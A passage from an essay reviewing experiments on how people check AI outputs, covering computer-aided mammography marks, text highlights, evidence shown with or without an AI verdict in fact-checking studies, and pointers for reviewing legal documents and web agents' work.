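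Most of the improvement came from mammograms where the mark was in the wrong place. This is suspicious, because people only had to report whether there was a cancer, not where it was, so someone who changed their answer to "present" because of a misplaced box would have counted as finding the cancer. Kunar thinks the result came from trust in the marks, not a more thorough second search. The second look lasted about half a second on average, compared with 1.3 seconds for the first.

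People may also search less carefully at first if they know they will see a computer's marks afterwards. *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?* (Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues, 2019) investigated this, and Kunar reports that its participants covered less of the image on their first search than people who expected no marks. When the marks were optional in another of Kunar's experiments, people requested them on only 34% of trials. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when marks appeared automatically, although their false alarms fell from 30% to 17%.

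A system can also grade its marks, using colour to show how strong the evidence is at each place instead of drawing the same box around everything above a threshold. In simulated tests published in 2016, novices chose the most likely target from six clusters of coloured dots and rated their confidence. They told targets from non-targets somewhat better with graded marks than with all-or-nothing ones, even when only the items above the threshold had grades. The advantage was weaker in the experiment that included rare targets, and people still missed targets more often when they were rare. The results support giving people more information in each mark, but they hardly test whether grades make anyone look beyond the marks, because six clusters gave people little opportunity to stop searching early.

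Warnings are easier to add than either change. Kunar and Watson first warned people that the marks could cause them to miss a cancer, but this made no difference. They then tried a much stronger warning, which said that the marks were often incorrect and told people to ignore them. When half the mammograms contained a cancer, people given this warning missed fewer cancers outside a misplaced mark and raised fewer false alarms than people told to use the marks. When the mark was correct, the two groups did equally well. The warning did not reduce misses when there was no mark.

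When cancers appeared in 10% of mammograms, the strong warning still reduced false alarms but no longer reduced misses. Targets are much rarer than this in most real screening. The comparison group had also been encouraged to use the marks, so some of the difference may come from the encouragement instead of the warning. Even people told to ignore the marks still followed them to some extent. Time pressure probably wasn't the reason, because in the high-prevalence experiment they had up to ten seconds for each mammogram but took only 1.6 on average.

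### From pictures to text

A highlighted sentence attracts the eye much as a red box does. But a novice can recognise the cancer as soon as they see it, whereas the lawyer may read the amendment and not realise that it matters until they connect it with the termination clause. People also tend to read text in order, so they could come across unmarked material that they would never look at in a picture.

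In *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2023) tested text highlights with 30 participants, most of them without a background in biomedicine. Each participant saw the titles and abstracts of 24 medical articles and judged whether a logistic regression classifier had assigned the right topic. The classifier was wrong for half the articles. For 12 articles, participants saw the classifier's confidence and could click to highlight the sentences that most influenced its prediction. For the other 12, they had neither feature.

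The extra features did not make people more accurate, but they improved people's opinions of the system and the task. Because the confidence values and highlights appeared together, the experiment cannot separate their effects. In interviews, people described reading the text, learning what unfamiliar terms meant and deciding whether the topic fitted. Qu and colleagues found that the features influenced all three activities and sometimes led to mistakes. They also cite earlier research on content moderation in which highlights led people to read only the marked parts.

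The way the system chose its highlights shows how this could happen. It estimated the probability *P* that each sentence belonged to the topic and set the strength of the highlight to

max(0, *P* − 0.5) / 0.5

Any sentence with a probability of 0.5 or less therefore had no highlight. A sentence that counted strongly against the topic looked the same as an irrelevant one. The instructions also told participants that unhighlighted sentences contained "no evidence". Anyone who believed this had a good reason to skip the sentences that might have shown the system was wrong.

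Qu and colleagues did not track eye movements, so they could not measure how much people skipped. An abstract is also short enough to read in full, which limits how much reading a highlight can save and how much it can lead people to miss, whereas a long contract has far more to skip. The visual effect of a red box may not carry over to contracts, but the influence of the odds probably does, since it depends on what people learn from the absence of a mark. If unmarked pages rarely contain anything important, a lawyer has the same reason to skim them as Kunar and colleagues' participants had to hurry past mammograms without a box.

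## The case for showing evidence without a verdict

In every version of the lawyer's task so far, the answer "yes" has appeared beside the highlighted clause. On the third view, showing that answer causes most of the harm, because the lawyer then checks only whether the clause fits the answer, not the open question of whether the client can leave. A clause that allows termination on two weeks' notice fits "yes" very well, so the lawyer approves the answer without reading as far as the amendment. If no answer were shown, the lawyer would have to work one out and would have a reason to read further.

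Another argument is that a check is useful when the checker's mistakes differ from the AI's. Someone who has read the AI's conclusion and a paragraph arguing for it will tend to make the same mistakes, so the check takes time without correcting much. With only quotations, readers can use what the AI found and still reach their own conclusion.

The computer scientist Tim Miller set out a detailed version of the idea, called evaluative AI, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The person chooses which possible answer to consider, and the system supplies evidence for and against it, without necessarily recommending anything. Irons and colleagues connect the idea to older research on automation, which found that automating information gathering often helped people, while automating the decision made them less able to notice and recover from errors.

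### The fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind

Jain and colleagues ran the fullest test. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained raters had judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the truth. Online workers not selected for fact-checking skill then judged the same sentences and could search the web.

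Some of the workers had help from a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to check facts. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, quoted relevant passages, explained what they implied for each claim and gave a judgment. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted runs. They used the majority judgment as its verdict and the share of runs that agreed with it as its confidence.

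The experiment involves two AI judgments. Everyone saw the chatbot's original sentence, but only some people saw the assistant's verdict on it. The experiment tests the effect of hiding that verdict. In the lawyer's case, one system would answer that the client may leave, and another would look up the relevant clauses without judging the answer.

Across all the sentences, the assistant's verdict was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual workers. The researchers therefore focused on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower. Its verdict was right on only 60.5% of these, and unaided people did better.

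Ten separate groups of about 72 people each judged these sentences along with some others. One group had no assistance. Eight groups saw different parts of the assistant's output. Of these, one saw the search results alone, one saw the search results with the selected quotations, and six saw combinations that included the assistant's reasoning, judgments or confidence. The last group saw a debate, which consisted of two outputs supporting opposite ratings. The researchers warned all the assisted groups that the information might be misleading.

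| What people saw | Correct when the assistant was right | Correct when the assistant was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and judgments | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row and the assistant's 60.5% accuracy.)

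People shown quotations did significantly better than unaided people when the assistant was right, and no worse when it was wrong. Adding the assistant's reasoning and judgments raised their scores by about seven more points when it was right but lowered them by about 19 when it was wrong. People who saw all three therefore scored well below the unaided group on the sentences the assistant got wrong, which is over-reliance in the strict sense.

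If reaching the assistant's conclusion counts as accepting it, the figures can also be read in terms of sensitivity (d′), which is how well people told right verdicts from wrong ones, and response bias (c), which here is how far they leaned towards acceptance. Calculated from the group averages, d′ was about 0.85 without assistance, 1.18 with quotations and 0.95 with the full argument, while c rose from 0.14 to 0.23 to 0.60. The quotations mainly improved sensitivity. Adding the assistant's reasoning and judgments mainly made people readier to agree, and undid most of that gain.

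A simple model of copying fits these numbers well. Suppose that people who see the full argument adopt the assistant's verdict in a share *f* of cases and otherwise judge as the quotation group did. When the assistant is right, their accuracy is

*f* + (1 − *f*) × 79.3%

which equals 86% if *f* is about 0.32. When the assistant is wrong, their accuracy is (1 − *f*) × 64.0%, or about 43%, close to the 45% in the table. It is as if people kept the benefit of the quotations and then handed about a third of their decisions to the assistant.

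The harm from the full argument is better established than the gain from the quotations. The harm had a p-value below 0.001 and appeared again when the researchers repeated part of the experiment with bonus pay. The overall gain from quotations had a p-value of 0.023, which is weak evidence when nine assisted groups were each compared with the unaided one. With bonus pay, people shown quotations scored 72.4% and unaided people scored 68.9%, but the difference was not significant.

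### Is the verdict itself to blame?

People who saw only the assistant's judgment did worse than unaided people when it was wrong, but the difference was not statistically significant. The same was true of people who saw only the reasoning. Over-reliance was statistically significant when people saw the judgment with either the reasoning or a confidence score, which suggests that the bare conclusion is not the whole problem.

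The smallest significant drop was 0.36 on the log-odds scale and the largest non-significant one was 0.34, a difference too small to read much into. The safest reading is that each element moves people somewhat towards the assistant's conclusion, and that an argument ending in a stated verdict moves them most.

The bonus version casts some doubt on the idea that people follow AI because checking isn't worth the effort. Workers could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Among unaided workers, the bonus raised accuracy on the sentences that the assistant got wrong from about 61% to 67%, so extra effort apparently helped. Yet even with the bonus, workers who saw the reasoning and judgments did much worse on those sentences than unaided workers. In the maze experiments, by contrast, higher pay had reduced the number of wrong suggestions that people accepted.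 People can see when a line in a maze passes through a wall, but a fluent argument from real quotations to a wrong conclusion has no such visible fault, and reading it more carefully may only make it more convincing.

### The combined system and the effect of practice

Jain and colleagues also tested whether people could improve on the assistant. They kept its verdict when its confidence was above 62% and gave the other 280 sentences to people, taking a majority vote on each. The assistant alone was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences. The combined system was right on 89.3% with unaided people and 91.3% with people who had the search results and quotations.

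The combined system achieved roughly three-fifths of the possible improvement. The assistant was right on about 92% of the sentences it kept, so even perfect judgments on the rest would have raised total accuracy only to about 93.5%. However, the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, which could slightly inflate the measured gain.

It is harder to say how much of this was due to the quotations. The unaided votes came from the study's first wave, while the votes with quotations came from a later wave that was open to everyone who had taken part before. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice could have contributed.

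A third wave, with about 471 people in each of four groups, suggests that it did. By then, unaided workers were right on 74.1% of the 280 difficult sentences, up from 67.3% in the second wave, and quotations no longer made a significant difference. The combined system reached 90.3% with unaided votes and 90.5% with quotations. Practice alone may therefore explain about half of the two-point advantage that the combined system had seemed to gain from people with quotations.

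Once workers had practised, the full output made them less accurate overall. Those who saw the quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores were right on 70.0% of the difficult sentences, four points below unaided workers. The copying model gives almost exactly this result. If people still adopted the AI's verdict, which was right 60.5% of the time, in about a third of cases and scored 74.1% on the rest, their accuracy would be 69.7%. Copying lowers accuracy only slightly when a person is hardly better than the AI, and lowers it more as the person improves.

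The benefit from quotations probably faded because the workers could search the web, and those who had learned to find good sources no longer needed the assistant to find them. Quotations may stay useful for checking a ninety-page contract, since even a skilled reader would still have to search the whole document. But the third wave shows that a trial with newcomers can overstate how much evidence helps people who check AI judgments every day.

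### Passages compared with explanations

An earlier experiment reached a similar result with an older model and a much smaller difference in overall accuracy. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online workers to judge claims written by other people to be hard to verify, half of them true and half false. Sixteen people saw only the claims. Another sixteen also saw ten Wikipedia passages for each claim, chosen by a search system and averaging 188 words each. A third group saw a short explanation by GPT-3.5, which had judged each claim true or false from the same passages and was right for 78% of them.

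| What people saw | Correct overall | Correct when GPT-3.5 was right | Correct when GPT-3.5 was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | |
| Passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.53 |
| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.01 |

Overall, the explanation gave the same accuracy in two-fifths of the time, but when it was wrong, people did worse than chance. They also spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially where it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted it. When people rejected a wrong explanation, it was most often because it contradicted itself.

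This comparison changes two things at once, because the explanation group saw a verdict but not the passages. A fourth group saw both, with citations linking the explanation to the passages, and was right 87% of the time when GPT-3.5 was right and 43% when it was wrong. That is eight points higher than the group that saw only the passages when GPT-3.5 was right, and eleven points lower when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues later found the same pattern. With sixteen people in a group, neither difference is large enough to rule out chance. The fourth group took 2.7 minutes per claim, so people did read the passages, but they still did somewhat worse on the claims GPT-3.5 got wrong than people who read the passages without an explanation.

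Irons and colleagues also removed the passages and the full article from their explanation group, but their results give more detail about what the explanation changed. The rates below are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance figures for their experiment on answers extracted from science articles.

| Support | Seconds per correct decision | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | d′ | c |
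|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 91% | 74% | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 84% | 81% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 98% | 41% | 1.8 | 1.2 |

People with explanations missed more than half of the wrong answers, yet their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones was almost the same as everyone else's. The explanations carried useful information, but they also made people much less inclined to reject answers, right or wrong.

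The design encouraged this. The researchers told people that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer whether or not it was right. It explained the error in some of the wrong answers anyway. Generally, though, people were reading a one-sided defense of the answer that they believed was an independent check, so it was fairly reasonable for them to trust it. The result is a warning about explanations written to justify a given answer, and it probably overstates the harm from an honest second opinion.

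People who used the passages accepted too few answers, 64.7% when 70% were right. The shortfall came mostly from answers that summarised several parts of an article, which three paragraphs might not cover. People with the full article judged these answers most accurately, although their lead over people with passages was not statistically significant. Irons and colleagues suggest that people who could not confirm an answer tended to reject it. A lawyer who receives three clauses and no verdict may likewise reject a correct "yes" because the clauses don't fully confirm it.

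### When the verdict stays on the screen

The view implies that evidence loses much of its value when it is shown with a verdict. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cannot test this directly, because everyone in the experiment saw the AI's verdict. It can show whether people who have seen a verdict still use the evidence.

The 208 participants each read eight claims taken from fact-checking websites. Every claim came with a verdict from Qwen2.5 (a mid-sized open model), the model's certainty as a percentage, and two evidence documents that participants could open with a click on the same screen. One group got no explanation, another read an explanation of the verdict, and a third read an explanation of the model's uncertainty. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

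Participants named the evidence most often as a basis for their decisions, citing it for 68% of them, compared with 52% for the explanation and 41% for the verdict. Nearly two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, people followed links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time. Putting the text on the same page seems to make people much more likely to open it, although the fact-checking task may also have made them more careful.

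People read less when they had an explanation. Without one, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that had one. But explanations did not significantly change how often people followed the AI when it was wrong. People used wrong predictions 36% of the time without an explanation, 39% with an explanation of the verdict and 32% with an explanation of the uncertainty.

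This result is more hopeful than that of Si and colleagues, who also showed passages and an explanation together. Here the evidence was much shorter, and the explanations quoted particular phrases from it, so people could compare the two. Several participants said they had spotted errors in the AI's logic this way. It was also easy to be cautious, because participants could choose "do more research" without saying the AI was wrong. Everyone saw the verdict, so it is unclear how many of the 36% would have made the same mistake unaided.

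In a pilot study, participants first judged whether each claim was true or false, with no time limit. After three sessions, the researchers saw that participants often read the evidence and paid little attention to the AI's verdict and explanation. To draw attention back to the AI, the researchers changed the question to whether to use its prediction and set a limit of five minutes per claim. The pilot suggests that people can disregard a verdict on the screen when the evidence is short, close at hand and sufficient to answer the question.

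### Quotations can carry a verdict

Readers may still be able to infer a hidden verdict from the evidence. If a system shows the lawyer three clauses and all three permit termination, the lawyer can guess the verdict.

Every quotation that people saw in the DeepMind experiment had been used to argue for the verdict that the researchers hid. The researchers took the runs that agreed with the assistant's majority verdict and showed people the quotations from the run that a separate scoring model rated highest. Their format rules also required the assistant to cite every quotation it selected in its reasoning.

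Even so, people with these quotations were right on 64.0% of the sentences that the assistant got wrong, slightly more often than unaided people. If the quotations had strongly implied the wrong verdict, accuracy should have fallen. Perhaps the search results shown with them gave people enough other material, or the quotations were sound and the assistant drew the wrong conclusion from them. Jain and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility as a weakness of sorting cases by the final verdict.

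This matters because opposite effects can cancel out in an average. Suppose the quotations were sound for three-quarters of the wrong verdicts and helped people by eight points, as they did when the verdict was right. For the overall gain to be 2.5 points, people must have lost about 14 points on the remaining quarter. If only half of the quotations were sound, the loss on the other half would be about three points. The experiment shows that evidence from an assistant with a wrong verdict did no harm on average, but not that misleading evidence is harmless without a verdict. The mere presence of sources can also raise trust.

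Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, separated a hidden verdict from one-sided evidence. Online participants estimated whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price, using six features such as its age and location. A simple statistical classifier supplied the weight of evidence that each feature *x* gave to each price band *h*:

weight = log [ *P*(*x* | *h*) / *P*(*x* | not *h*) ]

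A feature with a positive weight supports the price band, and one with a negative weight counts against it. One group saw the classifier's prediction and the weights for that prediction. A second group saw the same weights without the prediction. A third saw the weights for all three price bands, also without the prediction.

People who saw the evidence for all three bands made better decisions than those who saw the prediction. They over-relied on the classifier less, but under-relied on it slightly more. They also under-relied less than people who saw the evidence for a single hidden prediction. Getting the best result therefore required both hiding the prediction and showing the evidence for the alternatives.

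Their screen also revealed the classifier's prediction indirectly. The three price bands were equally common in the data, so the prediction was the band with the largest total weight, and anyone could find it by adding up the evidence. The benefit may have come from doing that addition. If so, the lawyer can be shown the AI's answer, provided they reach their own before relying on it.

### What hiding the verdict costs

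The most obvious drawback is time. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people with passages took a minute and a half longer per claim than people with explanations. Over 100 claims, 22 of which GPT-3.5 got wrong, that adds about two and a half hours. People with passages would get about four more of those 22 right, but about six fewer of the other 78. Irons and colleagues found a smaller gap of under eight seconds, and people with passages were still faster than people with the full article.

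In the DeepMind experiment, every form of assistance, including quotations, made people slower than working alone, and search results on their own slowed them most. Jain and colleagues suggest that people with quotations may have been following the links and reading more. That is good for accuracy, but someone with forty contracts to approve by evening wants a pointer to save time. If people would otherwise skip the check, an explanation that takes one minute could catch more errors than passages that take two and a half.

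Withholding a verdict also withholds information that people could use. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) had online participants judge statements based on Wikipedia. Participants were given a link to a Google search and, in some conditions, GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that the statement was true, shown as a number without quotations or argument. When people had to decide every case, they were right 72.3% of the time with the estimate and 68.9% without it.

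These participants relied too little on the AI, so hiding its estimate to prevent overreliance would not have addressed their mistake. Whenever GPT-4o put the probability below about a third or above about 70%, they would have done better to adopt its answer. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to people's overconfidence in their own information.

The result was different when the AI decided the confident cases and people received only the uncertain ones. The whole system was then right 74.9% of the time if people saw the estimate and 74.7% if they didn't, a difference well within chance. An AI's verdict is little help on cases where the AI is unsure, and Jain and colleagues found that it did harm on those cases.

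A rough calculation puts the results together. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the AI is right. By the figures from the DeepMind experiment, adding the reasoning and judgments to the quotations gains 6.7 points when the AI is right and loses about 19 when it is wrong, so it raises total accuracy only if

6.7 × *a* > 19 × (1 − *a*)

which requires the AI to be right at least 74% of the time. The same comparison between explanations and passages in Si and colleagues' experiment gives 70%. But once the AI is right more than about 76% of the time in the first case, or 73% in the second, its verdicts alone are more accurate than people who have read them. That leaves a band of only two or three points in which showing people the AI's argument and letting them decide gives the most correct answers. Below it, quotations or passages alone do better, and above it the AI does better by itself.

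The calculation assumes that people behave the same way whatever the AI's accuracy. This is doubtful, since cases that are easy for an AI are often easier for people too. Jain and colleagues did find that, where the assistant was more confident, some of the fuller forms of assistance beat quotations. Better models also leave fewer cases in the lower range. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the best division of labour would be only negligibly more accurate on their task than the AI alone if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o.

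A lawyer who has to sign the advice can't leave the decision to the AI, however accurate it is, and overall accuracy may not be what matters most to the client. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time and the DeepMind rates apply. Showing the lawyer the full argument would then lead to more correct decisions than showing the quotations alone. But it would still be the worse choice if approving a wrong answer did more than about seven times as much damage as rejecting a right one.

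## Is the hard part finding the evidence or weighing it?

A pointer mainly shortens the search for evidence, so its value should depend on whether people have more trouble finding the evidence or weighing it. Pointers should help most with long or cluttered material if people mostly struggle to find the evidence, but they should help little with material of any length if people mostly struggle to weigh it.

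The first two views of pointers also predict different results. Accuracy should rise under the first view, even if checks get only slightly faster, while under the second view checks should get faster but no more accurate.

### Long web pages

*PageGuide* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser extension that answers questions about web pages and marks the text or part of an image behind each answer. In the experiment, 92 students each judged eight answers from Google's Gemini models, four with marks and four without, and had up to three minutes for each. Across the study, half the answers were wrong.

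Some answers came from a single page. The researchers chose long, dense pages, with a median of about 10,000 words and 26 images. Other answers came from an AI agent, which carries out a task in several steps by itself. One task was to find a photo of a character from *The Matrix* and add the clothes she was wearing to an Amazon basket.

| Answers checked | Correct without marks | Correct with marks | Seconds without marks | Seconds with marks |
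|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 65% | 77% | 73 | 67 |
| From a single page | 53% | 62% | 77 | 75 |
| From an agent's steps | 76% | 88% | 80 | 74 |
| Evidence in text | 67% | 81% | 70 | 70 |
| Evidence in images, maps or charts | 63% | 74% | 87 | 78 |
| AI right | 71% | 86% | 82 | 71 |
| AI wrong | 60% | 70% | 76 | 77 |

The overall gains in accuracy and speed were both statistically significant. The published times are slightly inconsistent, because the overall averages are lower than those for either kind of task, but the saving is between four and six seconds both overall and for each kind.

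In the last two rows, d′ is roughly 0.8 without marks and 1.6 with them, while the criterion c rises only from about 0.15 to 0.28. These figures are approximate because they come from group averages rather than each student's own decisions. Still, the marks appear to have doubled the students' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones while making them only slightly more willing to accept answers.

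That fits the first view, but the two kinds of task should be considered separately. According to the study's questionnaire, the version without marks also left out the screenshots attached to each of the agent's steps. One student who worked without them complained, "I can only see the output". Part of the gain on these tasks may therefore have come from seeing the evidence at all, rather than from finding it faster.

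The single-page tasks are a cleaner test because everyone had the page. Reading 10,000 words takes about 40 minutes, but the students spent just over a minute. Without marks, they were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance, so many of them must have guessed or given up. A pointer can't save much time for someone who has stopped looking, but it can lead them to evidence they would otherwise have missed. The benefit is then greater accuracy rather than speed.

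The gain on single pages was nine points. With about 184 answers in each condition, the margin of error is around ten points, so this result alone could be due to chance. The marks were also incomplete, since the model identified only 60% of the relevant evidence when Nguyen and colleagues tested it on the single-page tasks.

### Text and images

Marks saved readers nine seconds when the evidence was in an image, map or chart, but no time when it was in text. One likely reason is that readers can scan text for a keyword or heading, but have to look over a whole crowded map to find a car park. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that visual evidence takes more effort to locate and inspect by hand.

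But the visual marks could show relationships as well as locations. For example, the extension could draw boxes around a concert hall and a car park, then add a labelled arrow to show how they were related. The arrow leaves the reader less to work out, so some of the nine seconds saved may have come from less time spent weighing the evidence.

The students clearly searched text less when the evidence was marked. On single pages, where the evidence was sometimes text and sometimes visual, they selected text an average of 1.2 times per task with marks and 4.2 times without, and they also scrolled less. Checks of text evidence took just as long with marks as without, but were right more often. The students may have used the time they saved on searching to read the evidence more carefully. Accuracy rose by 14 points for text and 11 for images, but the study is too small to show whether those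 gains really differ.

### Confirming an answer and ruling one out

The marks saved 11 seconds on right answers but no time on wrong ones. A simple model of search predicts this difference. Suppose a document has 100 passages and each takes three seconds to scan. If one passage supports the answer, a reader finds it after about 150 seconds on average, and a pointer cuts that to three seconds. If the answer is wrong and no passage supports it, the reader needs 300 seconds to scan all 100 passages and be sure, with or without a pointer.

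When 80% of answers are right, the pointer reduces the average check from 180 seconds to about 62. Wrong answers account for 60 of those seconds, because the reader searches for support that doesn't exist. Busy readers will be most tempted to skip this search.

Even without marks, the students spent slightly less time on wrong answers than on right ones, so they can't usually have scanned the whole page before rejecting an answer. In *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023), freelance editors, writers and teachers were more thorough. They checked summaries of science fiction stories and scientific articles one claim at a time, with highlights on the sentences most likely to support each claim. Several said they had to search well beyond the highlights before they felt able to reject a wrong claim. Nearly all the participants also used keyword searches, and most thought the highlights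 couldn't replace reading the whole document.

A pointer can save time in checking a wrong answer if it leads to a passage that contradicts the answer. For example, if an AI wrongly says a contract allows early exit, a lawyer can catch the error quickly when the highlighted clause plainly forbids it.

### Many questions about one document

Krishna and colleagues also ran an experiment on stories averaging about 5,200 words. They planted an error in 50 claims from human-written summaries and left another 50 claims unchanged. Reviewers worked without highlights, with highlights from a matching program, or with highlights the researchers placed by hand.

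| Highlights | Accuracy | Median seconds per claim | Median seconds, first five claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 41 | 116 |
| Automatic | 92% | 48 | 85 |
| Placed by hand | 92% | 40 | 60 |

The first two columns of figures look like strong evidence against the search explanation. The stories were long, yet even highlights placed by hand didn't affect accuracy or the time spent on a typical claim. Krishna and colleagues conclude that highlights help little with long summaries unless the summary is mostly correct or copies its source closely.

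The last column suggests a narrower conclusion. On the first few claims about a story, good highlights nearly halved the time. After that, reviewers knew the story and had little left to search for. If reading a document takes time *R* and a reviewer then checks *k* claims against it, with a further short search *s* for each, the average search time per claim is

*R*/*k* + *s*

A pointer can save much of *R* when *k* is one, but much less per claim when *k* is thirty. The benefit therefore depends less on the document's length than on the amount of unfamiliar text per judgment. A lawyer with one question about each of forty contracts should gain far more from highlights than a lawyer with forty questions about one contract.

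The overall medians may also hide a real time saving. Cutting 55 seconds from each of the first five claims would save over four and a half minutes per summary, but it would barely change the median if the summary had many more claims. Accuracy had little room to improve, because these reviewers were careful, had passed a screening test and were right more than nine times out of ten without help.

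### Short documents that are hard to read

Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024), in *Traceable Text*, found that pointers helped a lot even with documents of 300 words, so length is not decisive. They gave 20 people, most of them from a hospital's patient and family council, medical notes with summaries by GPT-4. In one version, hovering over a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching words in the note. Participants then answered multiple-choice questions about the content.

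The links cut the average time from 2.5 minutes to 1.4. On questions where the summary contained an error, people with links gave 28 right answers out of 40, and people without them gave 5. When doctors had already corrected the summary and its links, accuracy was 90% with links and 75% without, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The notes were short but full of abbreviations and clinical terms. The summary mentioned an abnormal heart sound, which the note recorded as a murmur in a string of medical shorthand. A patient could read the whole note in two minutes without realising that this was the relevant line. Linking the two phrases showed the patient where the evidence was and explained part of it.

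Searching for evidence and weighing it are not fully separate, because recognising relevant evidence requires some understanding of it. A pointer can therefore help an outsider with material that an expert would understand quickly. It could also help a client read a contract that their lawyer knows well.

The study's design probably made the effect larger than it would be in ordinary reading. The researchers wrote each question so that people had to notice and resolve a disagreement between the summary and the note. People therefore knew roughly where to look, whereas a patient at home would have to suspect the error first. People without links were wrong on seven-eighths of the questions about errors, yet they were about as confident as people with links.

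### Highlights in legal documents

The experiment closest to the lawyer's work found a large time saving that is harder to explain. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, recruited 206 students from nine US law schools in 2022. Each student read three legal complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, and answered questions such as which state a company was licensed to do business in. The students worked without AI, with AI highlights, with a one-sentence AI summary, or with both.

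Students with highlights alone took an average of 941 seconds, 30% less than the 1,338 seconds of students without AI. The summary alone made no detectable difference. There was weak evidence that students with both were slower than those with only highlights. Average accuracy was between 85% and 88% in every group.

It makes sense that the summary didn't help. A sentence about an employer discriminating against a worker because of race doesn't include the state where the employer was licensed, or show where to find it. The student still had to search just as much text, and had to read the summary as well.

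The highlights are more puzzling, because nobody designed them to answer the questions. The commercial model that wrote the one-sentence summaries also produced the highlights, with darker shading on the words that had most influenced its summary. Students with highlights did no better than other students on questions whose answers were highlighted. In a companion paper, the researchers found that students divided their time among the sections of a complaint in the same proportions with or without highlights.

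These results do not rule out that highlighting made searching faster. The students had no time limit and could keep looking until they found an answer, so easier searching would have made them quicker without making them more accurate. Comparing the time they spent on highlighted and unhighlighted answers would be a better test than comparing their accuracy. Nielsen and colleagues suspect the explanation is partly cognitive and partly emotional, but they did not identify it.

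The unchanged division of time counts against the second view. Students with highlights were also as likely as the others to scroll to the end of a complaint. But the complaints had to be short enough for the model to process in full, and answers were spread throughout the text, so anyone who read only the marked words would soon have had difficulty answering the questions. A reader with one question about a ninety-page contract has much more opportunity to stop early.

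The students were also looking up facts, not deciding whether an AI judgment was right, and they saw only complaints that the AI had summarized well. Nielsen and colleagues describe an earlier test of the same model in which two legally trained employees checked the AI's summaries. The highlights cut their time from 148 seconds per complaint to 83, while highlights of words that appeared in both the complaint and the summary saved no time. With only two reviewers, the test shows little more than that the way highlights are chosen can matter.

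### Following an agent's steps

Pointers should be ideal for checking an AI agent's work, because most of the record of that work is irrelevant to the answer. In *Hansel*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 records from web-browsing agents. The agents took about 12 steps per task, and only a quarter of the steps contained anything a person would need to verify the answer. The rest were failed attempts, abandoned searches and routine navigation.

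The researchers built a tool that picks out the pages the agent relied on and highlights the evidence on them, though it sometimes picks the wrong pages. Fourteen people used it for four tasks and a standard interface, which showed the agent's answer and links to its sources, for another four. Both versions included the full record. Half the agent's answers were wrong, and people had to correct the mistakes as well as spot them.

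On tasks that people got right, they took an average of 130 seconds with the tool and 168 without it. With the standard interface, they kept switching between the agent's answer and a separate browser, where they often repeated the agent's searches. Some ignored the answer and did the whole task again. With the tool, people nearly always began with the pages it had selected, and in half of the successful checks they never left the tool. With the standard interface, they visited an outside page in all but two of the 42 successful checks.

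Part of this saving came from preserving the agent's page settings rather than from pointing to the evidence. The tool opened live copies of the pages with the agent's filters and search terms already in place. If the agent had searched for flats in the wrong city, a person could change the city and see the correct result straight away. An ordinary link would have led to a page without those settings, and restoring them takes time even for someone who knows where to look.

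People gave 46 right answers out of 56 with the tool and 42 out of 56 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Their confidence rose much more clearly, from 4.8 to 6.1 on a seven-point scale. Some participants found the evidence but did not weigh it properly. Zhang and colleagues observed that these participants checked only that the agent had taken the steps they expected, not whether those steps were correct.

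The same difficulty appears in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three studies with 12 people in each. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. Of three ways to summarise the agent's work, people found the most errors with one that listed the task's requirements, which gave them criteria for judging the answer as well as evidence to look at. They found fewer with a version that had citations, and the fewest with a flowchart of the process.

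The researchers then built a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. While the agent was working, some had also changed their minds about what would count as a correct answer, which a pointer to evidence cannot settle for them.

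Results look better when people only have to find facts. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about what an agent had done, such as which files it had produced. A redesigned display of the agent's record made them faster and raised their accuracy from 80% to 93%, although one very low score with the older display accounts for part of the gain. Finding the right line in the record answers a question like that, but it may not settle whether the agent chose the right product or contract clause.

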